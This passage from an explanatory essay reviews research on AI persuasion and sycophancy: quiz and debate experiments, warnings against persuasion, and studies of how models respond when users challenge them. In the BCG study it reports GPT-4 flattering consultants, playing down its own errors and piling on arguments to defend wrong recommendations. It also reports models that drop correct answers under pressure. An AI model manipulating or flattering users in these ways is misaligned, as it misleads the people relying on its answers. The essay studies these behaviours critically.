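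However, checking the logic doesn't reveal whether the mayor was abroad. A false explanation can be logical, and a reader needs a fact from outside the text to reject it. This may be why people who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. A similar reasoning test did predict resistance in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but their puzzles contained everything needed to work out the right answer.

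### One persuader or two

More persuasive advice helps people only if it is right often enough. In the quiz, Claude argued for the right answer about half the time, and the average of its two accuracy figures is 68.8%, slightly lower than the 70.2% that people achieved alone. With *r* as the share of questions on which Claude argues for the right answer, expected accuracy is

accuracy = *r* × 82.4% + (1 − *r*) × 55.1%

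At *r* = 0.55, the advice neither raises nor lowers people's accuracy overall. If Claude were right 95% of the time, people would get about 81% of the questions right. A more persuasive assistant increases both the gain from good advice and the loss from bad advice, so making it more convincing is no substitute for making it more accurate.

The effect of persuasiveness changes when another persuader argues for the opposite answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Judges chose the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive.

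Greater skill presumably also helped the debater arguing for the wrong answer. But its opponent could use the same skill to expose a misleading quotation or an omission, so the judges didn't have to find every flaw themselves. The opponent also had more of the story to quote, because its answer was true. In the quiz, by contrast, nobody challenged Claude when it argued for a wrong answer, unless the quiz taker knew better.

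An ordinary assistant is closer to the single persuader in the quiz. Nadia could ask it for the best case for September as well as July and compare the two. But no opponent would have looked for mistakes in either case, and both might rest on the same false belief about advertising prices.

### How careful people can be persuaded and misled

A large change of mind is not in itself a sign of weak scrutiny. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 20% chance that July is the better month, which means odds of 1 to 4. The assistant then gives her a fact that she would be four times as likely to hear if July were better than if September were. The rule for updating odds is

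new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence = ¼ × 4 = 1

Her odds are now even, a 50% chance. A second, independent fact of the same strength raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. She has moved 60 percentage points after two messages because she weighed each fact correctly. If she had stayed at 20%, she would have been ignoring evidence.

The calculation depends on why she is hearing these facts. An assistant instructed to argue for July will find something to say for July whichever month is better. A fact in July's favour is then weaker evidence, and its strength may fall from four to little more than one. A careful person should therefore change her mind less when she knows that the speaker is presenting only one side, even if every fact is true.

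She also has to judge whether the facts are true, which is difficult when there are many claims. The AI models in the 2026 experiments made about 37 factual claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. Reading six replies of 294 words at 240 words a minute takes more than seven minutes, which leaves little time to think about each claim, let alone look it up.

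Suppose a reader gets 22 claims, 7 of them false, roughly as in the most persuasive conditions in the 2025 experiments. If she picks four at random and checks them perfectly, she has an 81% chance of finding at least one false claim. But on average she will find only about 1.3 of the seven, so if she corrects only the errors she finds, more than five false claims will still influence her.

Spot checks protect her better if she responds to one error by trusting the source less overall, as some quiz takers did with Claude. She would then doubt the 15 true claims too, which is reasonable when she can't tell them from the false ones, but she would lose whatever she could have learned from them. She also has to check something in the first place, and participants in the political experiments had little reason to do so.

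### Whether warnings make people more critical

People who know that an assistant is trying to persuade them can discount its arguments in advance. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this with 3,208 Americans who discussed political issues with a language model. Some first read a warning that such models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate people and may emphasise one side of an issue.

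The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48% (95% interval: 37% to 59%). This figure is the average of separate percentages for each issue and strategy. Without a warning, attitudes shifted by about 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced this shift by about 2 points on average. The effect was clear on both measures. Adding which side the model would argue for to the warning made no significant difference.

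In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general notices that an assistant can make mistakes worked poorly. Orchinik and Rand's warning also covers motives, which may explain why it worked. Someone who expects a one-sided case can discount all of it instead of having to find individual mistakes. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly, so they seem to have applied the warning mainly to the conversation they were having.

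Participants may have thought harder about the arguments and looked for missing evidence, or they may simply have decided not to change their minds. The experiment can't distinguish the two because political opinions have no right answers. Orchinik and Rand say future work should try to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical. Repeating the quiz with their warning would show whether it improves people's judgement or only makes them harder to persuade.

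People can also become more resistant to persuasion without noticing a change in themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about AI by playing a language model in training. They became less susceptible to a persuasive AI, but neither their trust in AI nor their self-reported knowledge of it explained the effect. Questionnaires about trust and knowledge are therefore a poor way to tell whether people have started to examine what an AI tells them.

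Psychologists measure scrutiny more directly by asking people to list the thoughts they had while reading a message, then having coders count the objections. This method depends on memory, but it can distinguish someone who considered a claim and accepted it from someone who never considered it. Kelley and colleagues also measured scrutiny directly, by grading users' replies, but they found no significant difference between assistants and did not vary persuasiveness. To find out whether persuasive answers weaken scrutiny, researchers would have to give people the same true and false claims in more and less persuasive forms, let them look things up, and record both what they checked and what they adopted. If people then followed the more persuasive answers more often but checked them just as much, it would mean the answers had passed their scrutiny without weakening it.

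## What happens when a user challenges the assistant

A user who doubts an answer can look it up, but asking the assistant whether it is sure is quicker. This challenge only helps if the assistant responds differently when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

### How much a retraction reveals

Nadia's assistant has told her that advertising costs a third less in July. Suppose that 30% of its claims of this kind are wrong, and that when users ask "Are you sure?", it retracts 70% of its wrong claims and 60% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would retract 210 of the 300 wrong ones and 420 of the 700 right ones. A retracted claim is therefore wrong in 210 of 630 cases, or 33%, hardly more than before she asked. A retraction multiplies the odds that the claim was wrong by the ratio of the two rates:

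70% / 60% ≈ 1.17

If the assistant retracted 80% of its wrong claims and 10% of its right ones, the factor would be 8, and 77% of retracted claims would be wrong. When the assistant stands by its claim, the same method works with the shares of wrong and right claims that it keeps.

| Assistant's habit when challenged | Chance the claim is wrong if it retracts | Chance the claim is wrong if it stands firm |
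|---|---|---|
| Retracts 70% of wrong claims, 60% of right ones | 33% | 24% |
| Retracts 80% of wrong claims, 10% of right ones | 77% | 9% |
| Always retracts | 30% | (never happens) |
| Never retracts | (never happens) | 30% |

Nadia would learn nothing about July by challenging an assistant that always backs down or one that never does. Asking again probably wouldn't help much, because whatever made the assistant give way or stand firm the first time is still there.

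### Consultants who got more argument

In a working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues describe how consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. When the consultants questioned its analysis, GPT-4 argued harder for its original conclusion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

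Accounts of the study give different sample sizes. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, while Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports 72 who tried to validate the output, and 4,339 logged prompts. The Skills4Good AI newsletter *Is AI persuasion bombing you* mentions 132 attempts at validation. These are probably counts of different things. MIT Sloan describes a sister study in which 244 BCG employees chose among three brands of a fictional company, so 244 seems to be everyone who worked on the case with GPT-4, 72 the number who challenged it, and 132 the number of challenges. If so, only about 30% of the consultants challenged GPT-4, and those who did challenged it fewer than twice each on average. The others may have checked its figures against the case materials without saying so.

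Walsh describes three stages. GPT-4 first added statistics and other information to support its conclusion. If the consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered the consultant and stressed its effort, but kept the conclusion. After further questions, it combined claims about its credibility with more arguments and more rapport. The researchers sorted these tactics into the classical rhetorical appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. For example, GPT-4 defended its credibility by playing down its errors or suggesting that the consultant hadn't supplied the data. It appealed to emotion by writing "we" and telling the consultant, "You are correct in your assessment."

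Much of this would also be appropriate in defence of a right answer. An analyst who is right should show her calculations and compare the brands when a client questions her. The coding shows what kinds of appeal GPT-4 made, but not whether its reasons were good. GPT-4 also tended to get this case wrong, so the study mostly covers how it defends wrong answers. Without knowing how often it defends right answers as firmly, nobody can calculate how much the consultants should have inferred from its firmness. Longer arguments may also explain part of the escalation, since they leave room for more tactics.

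Downes (2026) also objects that the model dates from 2023, and he doubts that the case has a correct answer, since a business student might reasonably defend his own approach against a professor's. He adds that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer. This last point is strong where consultants asked GPT-4 for a justification, because it did what they asked, but weaker where they pointed out an inconsistency.

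An earlier trial answers part of Downes's doubt about the case. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 BCG consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One of their tasks was a brand strategy case, apparently the same one, in which the numbers were misleading unless the consultant noticed clues in interview notes. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the share who reached the answer that the researchers counted as correct:

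| Group | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 with an introduction to prompting | 60.0% |

Most consultants working alone reached the same recommendation, so the case was not just a matter of taste. Access to GPT-4 lowered accuracy by 14 to 25 points, but this doesn't measure the effect of arguing with it. If most consultants never challenged GPT-4, much of the loss may come from people who accepted its first analysis.

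It is therefore unclear how much harm the persuasion did. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that the flood of unrequested data could lead people to override their own expert judgement, and Randazzo told Walsh that users end up persuaded or "beaten down enough" to accept the output. But Walsh doesn't report how many consultants dropped a correct objection or changed their recommendation after one of these exchanges. To measure that, researchers could record each consultant's choice before the first challenge, then randomly have the assistant either defend its answer or rework the case from scratch. The difference in final choices between the two groups would show the effect of the defence.

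### Models that give up right answers

Other researchers have found the opposite failure, in which an assistant drops a correct answer because the user objects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this regressive sycophancy, and a change from a wrong answer to a correct one progressive sycophancy. A test has to measure both, because a model that never changes its answer will show no regressive sycophancy but keep all its mistakes.

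*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both in four small open models (three Qwen3 models and OLMo-2). Each model answered multiple-choice questions, either from exams in many subjects or from school science tests. Lee then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", let the model reply, and read its final answer from the probabilities it gave to the four letters. Some runs limited the reply to 96 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 70 English words. Others allowed 1,024, which was enough for the models to finish nearly all their replies.

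| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, exams | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, exams | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, exams | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, exams | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2, exams | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2, science | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

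The models corrected far more of their mistakes when they had room to work through the question again, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. A test that allows only a quick reply can therefore make a challenge look useless or harmful when it would help in practice. The two changes for OLMo-2 and the −1.3 for Qwen3-4B are small enough to be due to chance.

Dividing the corrected share by the dropped share gives only a minimum for the factor in Nadia's example, because Lee's correction rate leaves out cases where a model replaces one wrong answer with another. For Qwen3-4B on the exam questions, the factor is at least 1.5 with short replies and 3.2 with long ones. On the science questions, the same model with long replies dropped only 3.6% of its right answers and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones, a factor of at least 13.8. How strongly a retraction suggests that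 the original answer was wrong therefore depends on the type of question as well as the model.

Lee also works out when a user gains by always taking the model's final answer. If *a* is the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects and *k* the share of right answers it drops, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

The challenge raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B on the exam questions, this limit is 76%, and its accuracy was 66%, so the challenge helped. A model that was right 95% of the time but responded to challenges in the same way would lose about 11 points, because it would have many right answers to drop and few wrong ones to correct. As assistants become more accurate, they also have to get better at keeping their right answers when challenged, or users who routinely ask "Are you sure?" will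 make the answers worse.

A retraction from that 95% model would still be a useful warning, because the retracted answer would be wrong at least 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the model's answers in general. The user would lose accuracy by automatically adopting the new answer, but would gain accuracy if the retraction prompted her to look the matter up.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found less benefit from challenges. In its tests with short factual answers, a challenge without a reason led models to drop correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference. A model can rework a physics problem and find its error, but thinking longer won't correct a wrong date for a treaty. Many of the facts Nadia needs, such as advertising prices, are like the treaty date.

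An assistant's retraction may be less informative when the user's objection names another answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, largely kept their stated answers when the user objected. Every version further trained to act as an assistant sometimes gave way. When the objection named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. If firmly held answers are more often right, such retractions are a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

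Tests in which the user supplies an answer are also harder to interpret. *Don't Blame The Preferences* uses four levels of rebuttal, from "I don't think that's correct" to made-up justifications and citations. When the user names the right answer and the model adopts it, the model may have found its mistake or only copied the user. Giving way to an invented citation is not clearly sycophancy either, since the citation looks like evidence to a model that can't look up the source. A bare objection avoids both problems, although real users usually give some reason.

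Sycophancy rates for newer commercial models also vary greatly with the questions. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that can read images, including xAI's Grok 4.2, over several turns of pressure. One model's reasoning went along with the user in 95.7% of cases about medical images but only 0.9% in a test about social stereotypes. A single sycophancy score for a model is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to a particular user.

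### How one assistant can both argue back and give way

GPT-4 may have responded differently to the consultants than Lee's models did to their users because the situations differed. Lee's models had given one letter and could change it without contradicting anything else they had written. GPT-4 had usually produced a whole analysis, and a consultant who asked it to justify a figure was asking for more support for that analysis. A model that responds according to what its user seems to want will back down when that is a different answer and elaborate when it is reasons. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving one model both kinds of challenge on the same case.

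An assistant can also concede or apologise while keeping its answer. In Lee's exam test, OLMo-2 opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it dropped only about a fifth of its right answers. GPT-4 similarly apologised to the consultants and kept its recommendation. A user may mistake such an apology for a change of mind, which she can check by comparing the assistant's conclusions before and after the challenge.

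The opposite mismatch occurs in models that write out their reasoning before answering. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) put such models under pressure for eight turns. When the strongest reasoners failed, their reasoning most often stayed correct to the end while their stated answer changed to a wrong one. A user who sees only the final answer would think the assistant had reconsidered, although nothing in its reasoning supported the change.

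It may be hard to stop an assistant from abandoning right answers without also stopping it from correcting wrong ones. Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B to make it keep its answers, in a version of the test that left no room for reasoning. The model then abandoned none of its right answers, down from 6.1%, but it corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, down from 13.8%. It changed its answers less often without getting better at telling which were wrong. With full replies, Lee found no sign that a single internal tendency drove both kinds of change, so developers may be able to treat them separately when models have more room to reason. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference, though Lee tried this only with short replies.

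All of Lee's models are much smaller than today's leading assistants, which may respond differently. But the results still show that a low rate of dropped answers isn't enough to count as good behaviour.

### What developers want assistants to do

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its assistant should behave, tell the assistant not to flatter users or change its position solely to agree with them. They also rule out steering users towards an agenda of the assistant's own, for instance by manipulating them or leaving out relevant facts. Anthropic's equivalent, the constitution for Claude published in January 2026, calls for honest disagreement even when it is unwelcome. It permits Claude to influence people's beliefs through evidence and sound argument, and through appeals to emotion or self-interest only if they are accurate and relevant. Under both documents,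 the assistant should ask for clarification when a request is really ambiguous, but not needlessly.

By these standards, the assistant should change its answer in response to reasons but not pressure. When Nadia says half her customers are on holiday in July, that fact should count against July. When she asks "Are you sure?", she has given no new reason, so the assistant should recheck its claim and keep it if it finds no error. GPT-4's defence of its brand recommendation would fail these standards wherever it used flattery or an unsupported figure in place of a reason. Presenting more data would not break them, although enough data can obscure an objection just as effectively.

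The documents leave open the harder question of how long an assistant should keep arguing with someone who is wrong. *Persuade AIs*, an undated talk, describes a change in the Model Spec's example of a user who believes the Earth is flat. According to the speaker, the assistant at first said it could not agree, but later said that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it wasn't there to persuade anyone. The second reply avoids pressure but gives the user no reason to reconsider. The speaker was unsure how the assistant should respond.

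Evidence on whether assistants meet these standards is patchy. The newest models in Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark did fairly well on clarifying questions, but the benchmark did not test how models respond when a user disputes a reply. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to questions that contain false claims, and concluded that they push back ambiguously and ineffectively. The study covered five languages and involved 300 crowdworkers. Lee tested neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models, and Yao and colleagues tested only open models, so we can't tell from their rates whether GPT or Claude follows its developer's rules on changing an answer. A proper test would give the same assistant right and wrong answers to defend, challenge it with good reasons, bad reasons and no reasons, and count retractions separately for each combination.

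### Getting more from a challenge

These results suggest better ways to question an assistant. Nadia could ask it to work out the comparison again in full instead of asking for a yes or no, since Lee's models corrected more errors when they had room to reason. She could also start a new conversation and ask, "How do advertising prices in July compare with September?", without saying which month she prefers. Neither the assistant's earlier answer nor her objection would then influence the reply. The assistant may still repeat a false belief, so getting the same answer in both conversations is only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

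Most challenges in the Claude.ai logs seemed productive, but only outside evidence can settle who was right. A user can get such evidence by asking for a source and opening it. Skills4Good AI tells the story of a lawyer who doubts that a court case supports her argument. The assistant responds with three more authorities and a commentary, but she finds the problem only when she reads the original decision, which applied to consumer contracts, not commercial ones. The company sells training in such checks, and its story is not evidence of how often they are needed. It does show how a longer reply can leave the original question unanswered.

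According to Walsh, the researchers who ran the consulting study also recommend checking facts outside the chat. They advise companies to train employees to recognise persuasive tactics, to ask for neutral, academic replies, and to run separate "judge agents", language models that criticise another model's output. Recognising a tactic may help a consultant resist it, but it won't show which brand is the better investment. Advice on prompts also needs testing, because consultants who received an introduction to prompting did worse on the brand case than those given only GPT-4.

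A judge agent could catch errors that the user misses, and it has no earlier answer to defend. But if it works from the same spreadsheet and also overlooks the interview notes, it will approve the same wrong brand. Companies could test a judge on cases with known answers by planting errors in half of the analyses and measuring how often it objects to the flawed ones and to the sound ones.
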